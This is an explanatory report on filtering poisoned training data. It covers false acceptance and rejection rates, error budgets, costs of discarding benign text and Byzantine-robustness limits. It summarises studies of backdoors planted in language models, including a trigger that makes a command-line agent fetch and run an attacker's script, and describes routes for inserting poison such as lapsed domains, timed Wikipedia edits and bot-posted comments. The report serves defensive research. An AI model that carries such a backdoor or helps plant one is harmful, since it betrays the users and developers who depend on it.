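# Filtering Poisoned Training Data: False Acceptance, False Rejection and Byzantine-Robust Guarantees

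## Poisoned training data and the two errors of a filter

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of the training data so that the trained model behaves in a way its developers did not intend. One defence is to filter the data before training by scoring how suspicious each item looks and removing those that score above a cut-off. Here, an item is malicious, or poisoned, if an attacker inserted or altered it, and benign otherwise, even if it is odd, wrong or badly written. The filter can keep a malicious item, which is a false acceptance, or remove a benign one, which is a false rejection. For a given scoring method, moving the cut-off to reduce one of these errors either increases the other or leaves it unchanged.

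Large language models are exposed to this attack because developers train them on huge amounts of public web text. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that anyone can publish a page that might end up in a model's training data.

### How attackers get in

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so. The first exploits the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain name on the list lapses, whoever buys it decides what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections of captioned images. The second exploits Wikipedia's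 official snapshots. Moderators revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the snapshot process goes through articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article and edit the article just beforehand. The snapshot then keeps the bad version even after moderators fix the live page.

Both weaknesses can be addressed without a filter. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file deals with the lapsed domains, and randomising the snapshot order makes it much harder to time Wikipedia edits. Text that strangers post on other people's websites is harder to deal with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a poisoned comment would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets,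 and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then swapped poisoned text into the stored copies of those pages. The poison survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of what remained got through the cleaning steps of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, or roughly one success per 750 pages.

An attacker can make up for this low rate by automating comments. If about 250 documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, as Anthropic and its collaborators found, an attacker would need to try fewer than 200,000 pages. The estimated rate may be too high, since Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and could not see those sites' protections against bots.

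One of the cleaning steps was already a filter of the kind this report covers. A classifier scored each document for quality, and the pipeline dropped those below a threshold. But the filter's builders wanted to remove bad writing, not attacks. Pages with poisoned comments passed all the cleaning steps 5.5% of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2% of the time, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant.

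### What attackers want

Some attackers want to make the model worse in general. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) showed that adding 3% poisoned data to the training set of a simple classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, raised its error rate on test reviews from 12% to 23%, even with a filter in place. A developer who tests the model has a fair chance of noticing an increase that large.

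The other usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. When a file path containing the word "anthropic" appeared in the input, the backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. Given 32 attempts at each request containing the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the requests.

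On a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never issued the backdoor command. Their general abilities also looked normal. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. A developer who ran only the usual tests would therefore not find the backdoor, which is a good reason to look for it in the data. But the data may look normal too, since the more effective poison in this experiment was ordinary-looking technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix that mentions in passing which command runs at a certain path.

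There is no sharp line between the two aims. Anthropic's experiment used a backdoor that degraded the model's output to gibberish, but only after a trigger phrase. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor, with no secret trigger and no intended loss of general ability. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a continuum between general and targeted attacks. It also notes that targeted attacks may need fewer malicious participants, and that defences built for general degradation often fail against them. Testing a filter only against general attacks can therefore make it seem much more reliable than it is.

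The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences against data poisoning by when they act. Developers can remove suspicious samples before training, reduce the influence of bad samples during training, or examine the model and its inputs afterwards. Filtering belongs to the first group, and its practical advantage is that it happens before developers have paid for the training run.

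### Represent, score, cut

A threshold filter first represents each item as a vector, or list of numbers. For a document, these might be word counts or the values that a neural network computes while processing it. The filter then computes a single score from the vector and discards the item if the score lies beyond a threshold θ.

The version in Steinhardt and colleagues is about as simple as such a filter gets. Take the average μ of all the vectors in a class, say all the positive reviews, and score each review x by its distance from that average:

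s(x) = ‖x − μ‖, and discard x if s(x) > θ.

The filter keeps the points inside a sphere centred on the average of the clean data. This idealised version assumes the defender knows that average. A real defender has to estimate it from data that may already contain poison, so the attacker may be able to move the sphere.

A higher score here means a more suspicious item. Some papers use the opposite convention. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each document a credibility score between 0 and 1 and discards those below the threshold. The mathematics is the same once the sign is flipped, but the difference is easy to miss when comparing results.

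The first step limits the other two. If the vector leaves out whatever distinguishes the poison from ordinary text, no score computed from it can separate the two, whatever the choice of θ.

### Counting the errors

A filter's false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of malicious items that it keeps, and its false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of benign items that it discards. Each rate is calculated within one type of item, so it doesn't depend on how many items of the other type there are. For instance, if Steinhardt's sphere is just large enough to hold 70% of the benign items, its FRR is 30% whatever the attacker does.

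The joint risk R puts the two together. It is the probability that an item picked at random from the whole dataset is malicious and kept, plus the probability that it is benign and discarded. Wang and colleagues use this quantity in their main theorem. Write ε for the malicious share, the fraction of items that are malicious. The chance that a random item is malicious and kept is then ε times FAR, and the same reasoning for benign items gives

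R = ε·FAR + (1 − ε)·FRR.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 documents, of which 200 are poisoned, so that ε is 2% of documents. The filter sorts them like this:

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Benign | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,320 | 680 | 10,000 |

FAR is 10 out of 200, or 5%, and FRR is 490 out of 9,800, also 5%. The filter made 500 mistakes on 10,000 documents, so R is 5% as well. The three rates agree only because FAR and FRR happen to be equal. The filter caught 95% of the poisoned documents, but only 190 of the 680 documents it discarded, about 28%, were poisoned. Benign documents outnumber poisoned ones by 49 to 1, so even with a 5% error rate on benign documents, the filter discards more of them than poisoned ones. If only 20 of the 10,000 documents were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would discard 19 poisoned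 documents and 499 benign ones.

Because of the weighting in R, a filter that discards nothing has a lower joint risk (2%) than the filter in the table (5%), even though its FAR is 100% and its FRR is zero. When poison is rare, a low R is therefore weak evidence that a filter stops attacks. In this dataset, even a proof that R never exceeds 2% would leave room for every poisoned document to get through. Judging how well a filter stops attacks requires FAR on its own.

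The benign items a filter discards are the unusual ones rather than a random sample, so an overall FRR of 5% could mean a much higher rate for some dialect or subject. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) argues that in areas without a clear right answer, such as content moderation, discarding outliers can amount to ignoring the views of minorities.

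Many papers report "false positives" and "false negatives" instead, but they differ in which class they call positive. In a spam filter, the positive class is usually spam. In the results of Wang and colleagues, a stealthier attack lowers the true *negative* rate, so "negative" there apparently means malicious.

### Byzantine sources

Much of the theory about filtering uses the word "Byzantine" for the worst kind of contributor. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), a paper about computer systems in which some components fail. In the paper's analogy, generals camped around an enemy city have to agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, which has to work whatever the traitors do, even if a traitor tells one general to attack and another to retreat.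 If messages are unsigned, a single traitor among three generals is enough to make agreement impossible.

The same three researchers had already introduced the problem, without the name, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because stories attract attention to a problem. The generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

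A Byzantine data source is a contributor who may send anything, including submissions coordinated with other contributors. Its errors can do more harm than those of a merely unreliable source. Suppose 100 sources each report a number, and each is off by about 10 in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the average is off by only about 1. If all 100 agree to be off by 10 in the same direction, the average is off by 10, and collecting more such sources does not help. Neural networks seem to behave similarly. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a great deal of random error in their training labels, while tiny amounts of deliberately chosen error can produce specific mistakes.

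Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a training procedure cannot tolerate even one Byzantine contributor if it combines updates by any fixed weighted sum, including a plain average. That contributor can choose its update to offset all the others. For example, if nine sources report 10, the tenth can make the average 50 by reporting 410.

A threshold filter would easily catch the 410. But an attacker who knows roughly what the honest reports look like can submit values within their normal range that consistently err in one direction, and Avent and colleagues warn that such tailored contributions are difficult to detect. Wang and colleagues call their filter Byzantine-tolerant but assume that malicious sources act independently, which rules out the coordination that "Byzantine" normally allows for.

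### Results from neighbouring problems

Some of the theory relevant to filtering training data was developed for other kinds of data. Wang and colleagues' filter is for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and a language model answers from them. Other results come from federated learning, in which many parties train one model together by sending updates, rather than their data, to a central server.

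A theorem about a RAG filter can apply to training data because FAR and FRR depend only on the items, the score and the threshold, not on how a document is used after the filter keeps it. If a training corpus satisfies the theorem's assumptions, the bound on the errors holds there too. But those assumptions are harder to satisfy with training data. A RAG filter can compare several documents that different known sources supplied in answer to the same question, whereas crawled web pages are not collected to answer a question and often have no reliable record of who wrote them.

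In federated learning, a participant with poisoned data computes a bad update and sends it. A Byzantine participant may send any update, including that one, so data poisoning is a special case of Byzantine behaviour. As Avent and colleagues point out, a defence that provably withstands arbitrary updates from some number of participants also withstands poisoned data held by the same number.

Even if no defence can stop arbitrary updates, one might still stop poisoned data, because an attacker who can only poison data might be weaker. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved, for one class of systems, that an attacker who can steer the shared model to a chosen target with fabricated updates that settle down over time can also get as close as desired to that target with fabricated data. Their proof requires a convex loss (an error function without separate valleys in which training could get stuck)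 and a system in which any honest participant who supplies enough data ends up with the model they wanted. Large neural networks do not have convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them.

Federated learning guarantees assume a limit on the number of bad participants, but a web corpus has only pages on sites. If each website counts as a participant, a spammer could use the comment attack to leave one poisoned comment on each of a thousand honest websites, and all thousand would have to count as Byzantine.

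## Setting the error budget: surviving poison and lost good data

Anyone building a filter needs to know how much of each error they can tolerate before choosing a score or a threshold. The tolerable amount of false acceptance depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker can put in the training data and how many can stay there without doing harm. The tolerable amount of false rejection depends on what the model would have learned from the discarded documents and on whose documents they are.

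### How much poison a model can absorb

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. On that assumption, attacks get harder as datasets grow, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and collaborating institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the source of the 250-document result. They trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with larger models getting more data. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

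Each document for the gibberish backdoor contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

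The amount of clean data made almost no difference to how many poisoned documents the attacker needed. The 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but the same 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. A plausible reason is that more clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models offset this by needing fewer examples to learn something. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attacker needed.

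Gibberish is simple to teach, though, and it may not last. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning, but they warn that these tests used fairly small models and a simplified version of what developers actually do.

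The command-line backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with 0.1% of the tokens survived three stages of clean training. In their largest model, its success rate, counted over 32 attempts, was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, so the final stage did nothing to remove the backdoor. On any single attempt, the finished agent issued the command about half the time.

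With the same data and the same amount of poison, the final success rate was 13.1% for a model with 600 million parameters and 92.7% for one with 4 billion. A dose of poison found to be harmless in a small model may therefore be too high for a large one.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses. Judging by the length of their documents, their 0.1% budget is about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the backdoor did not appear in any of five runs. With 2,500, it appeared for at most 1.4% of triggered requests. With 50,000, it appeared for 0.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 20.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had trained on a smaller corpus. Each of these was a single run, so the exact figures don't mean much. But how many poisoned documents are harmless depends on what the attacker wants, since 250 documents reliably produced gibberish but had no visible effect on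 the agents.

### From survivors to a tolerable FAR

Suppose the attacker inserts M poisoned documents. The filter keeps a fraction FAR of them, so on average FAR × M survive. If K is the largest number of survivors that does no harm, the filter needs FAR × M ≤ K, or

FAR ≤ K / M.

For the gibberish backdoor, K is at least 100, and since nobody tested the numbers between 100 and 250, 100 is the safe choice. The filter then has to meet these targets:

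| Poisoned documents inserted | Highest tolerable FAR | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40% | 60% |
| 2,500 | 4% | 96% |
| 25,000 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the rule. Neither does ε, except through M.

A filter with a high detection rate can still leave enough poisoned data for an attack to work. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for a system that recognises spoken commands. In one experiment the filter removed 99.0% of the poisoned recordings, but the attacker had inserted about 5,400, so 54 remained. A few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply. If the system could tolerate only 20 poisoned recordings, the filter would have had to remove 99.6% of them.

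Results for text can be much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on a set of maths problems containing 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 benign ones, with the cut-off set to flag 2% of the data. Most configurations caught no poison. The best caught 40%, a FAR of 60%. At that rate, 150 of 250 poisoned documents would get through, more than the 100 that Souly and colleagues found harmless.

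The FAR should stay below K / M, because the number of survivors varies from one attack to the next. If the filter's mistakes are independent and there are 250 poisoned documents, a FAR of 40% lets more than 100 survive almost half the time. A FAR of 30% leaves 75 on average, give or take about 7, and more than 100 would be very unusual. But the mistakes may not be independent. If an attacker writes all 250 documents from one template, the filter will probably score them alike. An average FAR of 10% could then mean that nine attacks in ten fail completely and one in ten gets every document through.

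Hu and colleagues inferred from their experiment, without running a filter, that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning a FAR close to zero. The rule gives a similar answer. If an attacker inserts 500,000 documents and the largest dose known to be harmless is 250, FAR can be at most 0.05%. However, the experiment did not test the most effective combination, the largest model with an ordinary file path as the trigger, at any dose between 250 documents and the full budget. Its true K could be far above 250, in which case a much less accurate filter would be enough, but a developer can't count on that without testing it.

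### A corpus of 100 million documents

If a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a filter with a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 1% keeps 25 of them and discards the other 225, along with about a million benign documents. This is good enough against the gibberish backdoor, because 25 poisoned documents is well below 100. But only about one in 4,400 discarded documents is poisoned, so having people review the discards to recover the good ones is unlikely to be practical.

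If the attacker inserts 2,500 documents, the filter lets 250 through and the attack works again. The filter has multiplied the number of documents the attacker must insert by 1/FAR, which is ten here. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to plant ten times as many documents. Graf and colleagues estimate one success per 750 pages, so someone posting poisoned comments would need to try about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. That would be a real obstacle for someone typing the comments by hand, but perhaps a small one for someone using a bot.

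To get back to 25 surviving poisoned documents, the defender needs a FAR of 1%. With the same score, that requires a stricter threshold, which would probably reject more than a million good documents.

The joint risk R was already lower for keeping everything than for filtering when 2% of the documents were poisoned, and it is even more misleading here. Keeping everything gives an R of ε, or 0.0000025. The filter with a FAR of 10% and an FRR of 1% defeats the attack, but its R is about 0.01, roughly 4,000 times higher.

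Proving that R is at most r guarantees only that FAR is at most r/ε, which is no limit once r reaches ε. Guaranteeing a FAR of at most 10% in this corpus through R alone would require proving that R is at most 0.00000025. That allows 25 errors in 100 million documents, counting both false acceptances and false rejections, and no filter for web text is likely to meet that standard. Robust statistics offers guarantees in which the possible damage shrinks with ε, but a backdoor that needs 250 documents regardless of corpus size does not weaken as the corpus grows and ε falls.

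### Putting a price on each error

R counts every mistake equally. Giving each kind its own cost leads to the expected loss per document:

L = ε·FAR·c_m + (1 − ε)·FRR·c_b.

Here c_m is the penalty for keeping one malicious document and c_b is the penalty for discarding one benign document. Setting both to 1 gives R again.

In the corpus of 100 million documents, the filter avoids 225 costs of c_m each and adds about a million of c_b each, so it is worth using if c_m is more than about 4,400 times c_b. The developer has to estimate both costs. Suppose a successful backdoor takes 250 documents to plant and would cost $10 million in harm, investigation and retraining. Dividing that cost evenly among the documents gives a c_m of $40,000, so the filter pays for itself if the average discarded document is worth less than $9. If the developer thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that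 anyone has attacked this corpus, that threshold drops to just under a cent. The developer has to guess this probability too, and it affects the decision as much as either cost does.

Spreading the harm evenly across poisoned documents also misstates it. The formula assigns $1 million of harm to the 25 survivors, though 100 documents had no effect in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the attacker inserts 2,500 documents and the filter removes 2,250, the formula counts $90 million of harm prevented. But the remaining 250 are enough to plant the backdoor, so the filter has prevented none of the harm.

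A sounder procedure is to set FAR first, from K / M with a margin, and then choose, from the filters that meet it, the one whose false rejections do the least harm. The weighted formula remains useful for comparing filters that all meet the target, and for attacks whose harm grows steadily with each document.

The harm from false rejections is easier to measure than the harm from an attack, because no attack is needed. One can train one model on clean data and another on the same data after filtering, then compare them. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) showed why the clean comparison matters, using defences that repair an image classifier after training. Papers on such defences usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. When Xu and colleagues applied eight defences to near-identical models with essentially no poison, seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage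 points, and the eighth ruined the model. Part of the loss reported for a poisoned model therefore comes from the defence itself.

FRR can also be measured on clean data, where every removal counts as a false rejection. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for captioned images on collections with no injected poison. These include a mixture of several collections, because a filter that works well on one source may start discarding items when that source is only part of the data.

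### What the discarded text was worth

Developers already discard most of the web to improve data quality, and the effects of that filtering give some idea of what benign text is worth. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of various sizes on a sample of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the data as often as it helped. The filters kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens.

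Training on the raw sample gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but the best when there was enough of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text better when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered version, while a 15-million-parameter model trained on raw data seemed unlikely ever to match its performance on most of the filtered versions. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that raw data would overtake one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ they estimated for the largest training runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their samples never exceeded 10 billion tokens.

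So c_b can be negative. A developer with only enough compute to train on a fraction of the web gains by dropping its worst pages, and falsely rejecting one of those does no harm. With more compute, the same page becomes worth keeping. None of this evidence comes from a poison filter with an FRR of 1%, though. Such a filter discards far less text than any of the five, but it discards text it scores as unusual, which could include text that is both good and rare.

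These experiments also show that junk text is a poor substitute for poison. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model ended up better at every amount except the largest, and they expected that amount to help too with more training. They suspected that consistently false text would have a different effect, because a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it.

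The harm from each false rejection, c_b, also depends on whether other documents contain the same information. *CleanBase* (2026), which is about removing malicious documents from the databases that RAG systems search, points out that losing some benign documents may do little harm if others contain similar information. For example, c_b is near zero for the hundredth copy of a news agency story, but not for the only long document in the corpus about a village's irrigation system.

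The developer can also lose less good data by removing smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models without damaging their knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding individual tokens from training, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology. Their filter targeted a topic rather than an attack, so token filtering may not work as well against poison. But if the poison is one comment under a clean article, a filter that can remove just the comment can keep the article.

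### Whose data the filter discards

False rejections fall mostly on unusual items. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) measured how unequal the risk can be in a simulation where ten oilfield sites used federated learning to train a shared detector of network intrusions. The servers computed a reference update from a small set of trusted data and rejected any site's update that was too large compared with the reference or too different in direction.

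When the size limit was 1.5 times the reference, the servers rejected 43.5% of the honest updates. They accepted 82.4% of updates from the third of sites whose traffic most resembled the trusted data, and 33.7% from the third that resembled it least. At 3.5 times the reference, they rejected 0.9% of honest updates, and accepted 99.2% and 99.6% from those two groups. Early in training, honest updates had typically been 1.22 times the size of the reference and never more than 2.07 times. The tighter limit therefore excluded the larger honest updates, which came disproportionately from sites with unusual traffic.

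The tight limit brought no visible benefit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.688 on clean data with the tight limit and 0.708 with the loose one. Against attackers who reversed and enlarged their updates, it scored 0.683 and 0.696. The loose limit did let in backdoor updates that attackers had scaled up threefold. These succeeded 87% of the time, but shrinking large updates after accepting them reduced this to 5%. Ordinary backdoor updates, which were small and pointed the right way, succeeded every time at the loose limit.

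Aljumaily and colleagues found the same bias in multi-Krum, a well-known method that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours. They had configured it for three attackers among the ten sites, and it rejected 30.0% of updates even when there were no attackers. It accepted 93.5% of updates from typical sites but 40.7% from atypical ones. They point out that the shared detector most needs data from the atypical sites, which are the ones that see the rare kinds of attack.

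For text, the closest evidence again comes from filters with another purpose. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that developers use to remove hateful, toxic or sexual text before training. Their sample was 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of the filters had flagged. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, flagged 76.8% of the sampled sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women, 47.3% of those that mentioned men, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central America.

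Because every sentence in the sample had already been flagged by at least one filter, these percentages are much higher than the share of all such mentions on the web that the list would remove. The filters also disagreed, so whose text is removed depends heavily on which filter the developer picks. A toxicity classifier flagged 8.1% of the Central American sentences, while another classifier flagged 0.4%. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

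Stranisci and colleagues also had two student annotators decide which of 500 sentences they would remove. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' error rate, since the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. A poison filter has to meet a stricter standard anyway, since unpleasant text can still be benign.

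Filters vary as widely in how much they remove as in what they target. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured how many mentions of named entities, such as people, different filters remove from a sample. The list of sexual vocabulary removed between 1% and 4.2% of mentions, while filters that compare whole documents with a model of good text removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. Quality filters still left most of the toxic sentences in place, so discarding a lot of benign text doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch harmful text.

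None of these biases would show up in an overall FRR. If a dialect makes up 1% of the benign documents, a filter can discard half of the documents in that dialect and 0.5% of the other benign documents, and its overall FRR will be only about 1%. To find the problem, the developer has to run the filter on text in that dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025) does this for African American Language, which an older block list was known to remove disproportionately. It tests 16 automated filters on web pages and on separate collections of dialogue, hip hop lyrics and social media posts. Comparing the results can show whether a filter reacts to the dialect or to the kind of page it usually appears on.

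An error budget can limit each group's FRR as well as the average. In the cost formula, this means splitting the term for benign documents by group and giving a higher c_b to groups with few substitutes in the corpus. A developer who sets c_b by document count alone will tend to favour the filter that discards the rarest text.

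## Stating how much of the data may be malicious

Most guarantees for filters assume that at most a fraction ε of the data is malicious. Interpreting ε also requires knowing what the attacker can do to the data and what ε is a fraction of.

### What the attacker can see and change

In Huber's contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each item is honest with probability 1 − ε and malicious with probability ε. If X is the distribution of honest items and N is a distribution of the attacker's choosing, the dataset is a sample from

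P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

The attacker may know what honest data looks like in general, but adds items without seeing the ones the developer collected. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model called strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects all n items the developer collected and replaces up to εn of them with anything.

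A filter can remove documents that an attacker added, but it can't restore documents that the attacker removed. Suppose ten documents out of 1,000 describe a rare drug interaction, and an attacker replaces those ten with obvious spam. A perfect filter discards the spam and keeps the other 990 documents, so its FAR and FRR are both zero, but the model gets no training data about the interaction. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about estimating an average. Under strong contamination, even a method that identifies every good sample may get the average wrong, because the attacker chose which good samples remain.

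Real attacks usually fall between Huber's model and strong contamination. An attacker can read much of the public web before writing any poison, which Huber's model doesn't allow, but one who only posts new pages can't remove anyone else's. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain, however, replaces the images it used to host. A developer who isn't sure which model applies is safer assuming strong contamination, because it also covers weaker attackers.

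### Why one half is the limit

Suppose a dataset consists of two equal groups, A and B, and either could plausibly be what honest data looks like. For example, half the reviews of a restaurant praise it and half complain about it, and nothing else is known about the restaurant. In one possible world, the A reviews are honest and an attacker wrote the B reviews. In the other, it's the reverse. The data is the same in both worlds, so the filter does the same thing in both. Say it discards a fraction a of group A and a fraction b of group B. Then:

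| | FRR | FAR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is honest | a | 1 − b | 1 + a − b |
| B is honest | b | 1 − a | 1 + b − a |

The two sums add up to 2, so FAR + FRR is at least 1 in at least one of the worlds. Discarding items at random does equally well, because removing a fraction p of all items gives an FRR of p and an FAR of 1 − p. Since ε is one half here, the joint risk R is half of FAR + FRR, so R is at least 50% in at least one of the worlds, whatever score or threshold the filter uses.

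*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the same argument for estimating an average. If the attacker controls more than half of the data, there can be several fake populations. With 80%, the attacker can build four, each as large as the honest one.

The argument fails if the developer knows something that rules out one of the groups. For example, a filter that discards pages of random characters would work even if such pages made up 90% of the corpus. The limit applies to filters that have to learn what normal data looks like from the suspect data.

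A filter can still be unreliable when ε, the assumed malicious share, is below one half. Suppose 70 of 100 sources agree, 30 differ, and the developer assumes that up to 30 are malicious. The 30 dissenters could be the attackers, or they could be an honest minority, with 30 attackers hiding among the 70. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses this ambiguity to prove a lower bound on the error of any method when honest sources differ from each other. Judging by size alone, a filter can't rule out that a distinctive benign group with a share of ε or less is the attack, so assuming a larger ε puts larger minorities at risk.

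Collecting more data doesn't remove the ambiguity. If 50 of 100 reviews are positive and up to 10 are fake, the positive share among the honest ones could be anything from 40/90 to 50/90, or 44% to 56%. The range is the same with a million reviews if up to 10% are fake. Diakonikolas and Kane show a similar limit on estimating the average of bell-curve data. Even in Huber's model, the worst-case error is at least proportional to ε, however large the sample.

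### One third for generals, one half for a filter

If messages are unsigned, more than two-thirds of the Byzantine generals must be loyal, which is a stricter requirement than more than half. Lamport and colleagues show why using a commander and two lieutenants. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 would have to obey the commander if Lieutenant 2 were the liar, so he must attack whenever the commander tells him to. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat.

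Lamport and colleagues extended the result to larger armies by replacing each of the three generals with a group of generals. They also proved that agreeing on an approximate time of attack is no easier than agreeing on an exact one. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because a lieutenant can show the other what the commander wrote.

When one developer filters a single copy of a dataset, an attacker can't show different data to different decision-makers. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, consider participants who train a model together, either as a network of peers or through a trusted central server. The peers can imitate a trusted server if fewer than a third of them are faulty. With a real trusted server, methods can tolerate any number of faulty participants below half. Wang and colleagues' theorem about comparing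 documents across sources also assumes that fewer than half of the sources are malicious.

The stricter limit could matter again if several teams download the same list of web addresses and need identical filtered datasets. Whoever owns a lapsed domain on the list can send each team a different image, much like the treacherous commander. Cryptographic fingerprints of the files prevent this too.

### A share of what?

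Suppose 30% of sources are malicious and each submits ten times as many documents as an honest source. For every 70 documents from honest sources there are 300 from malicious ones, so 81% of the documents are malicious. In general, if a fraction p of sources is malicious and each submits k times as much as an honest source, the malicious share of documents is

pk / (pk + 1 − p).

With p at 30%, the attackers have a majority of the documents once k exceeds about 2.3. A theorem that assumes fewer than half of the sources are malicious still applies if the filter gives each source one vote, but not if it counts documents. The developer could limit how many documents it accepts from each source, but this helps only if new sources are hard to create, since otherwise the attackers can register more of them.

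The malicious share can also be higher in part of the data than in the whole. CIFAR-10, a common test set for image classifiers, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If an attacker poisons 250 images, all labelled "frog", they make up 0.5% of the dataset but 5% of the frogs. A filter that compares each image with the rest of its class, like the one in Steinhardt and colleagues, has to tolerate a malicious share of 5%. In text the difference can be much larger. If only the attacker uses a certain trigger phrase, 100% of the documents containing it are malicious, even if they are a millionth of the corpus. A filter that compared only those documents would face a share far above the one-half limit.

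When poison is in comments, the value of ε depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. If a 50-word comment under a 950-word article is malicious, the whole document counts as malicious, but only 5% of its words do.

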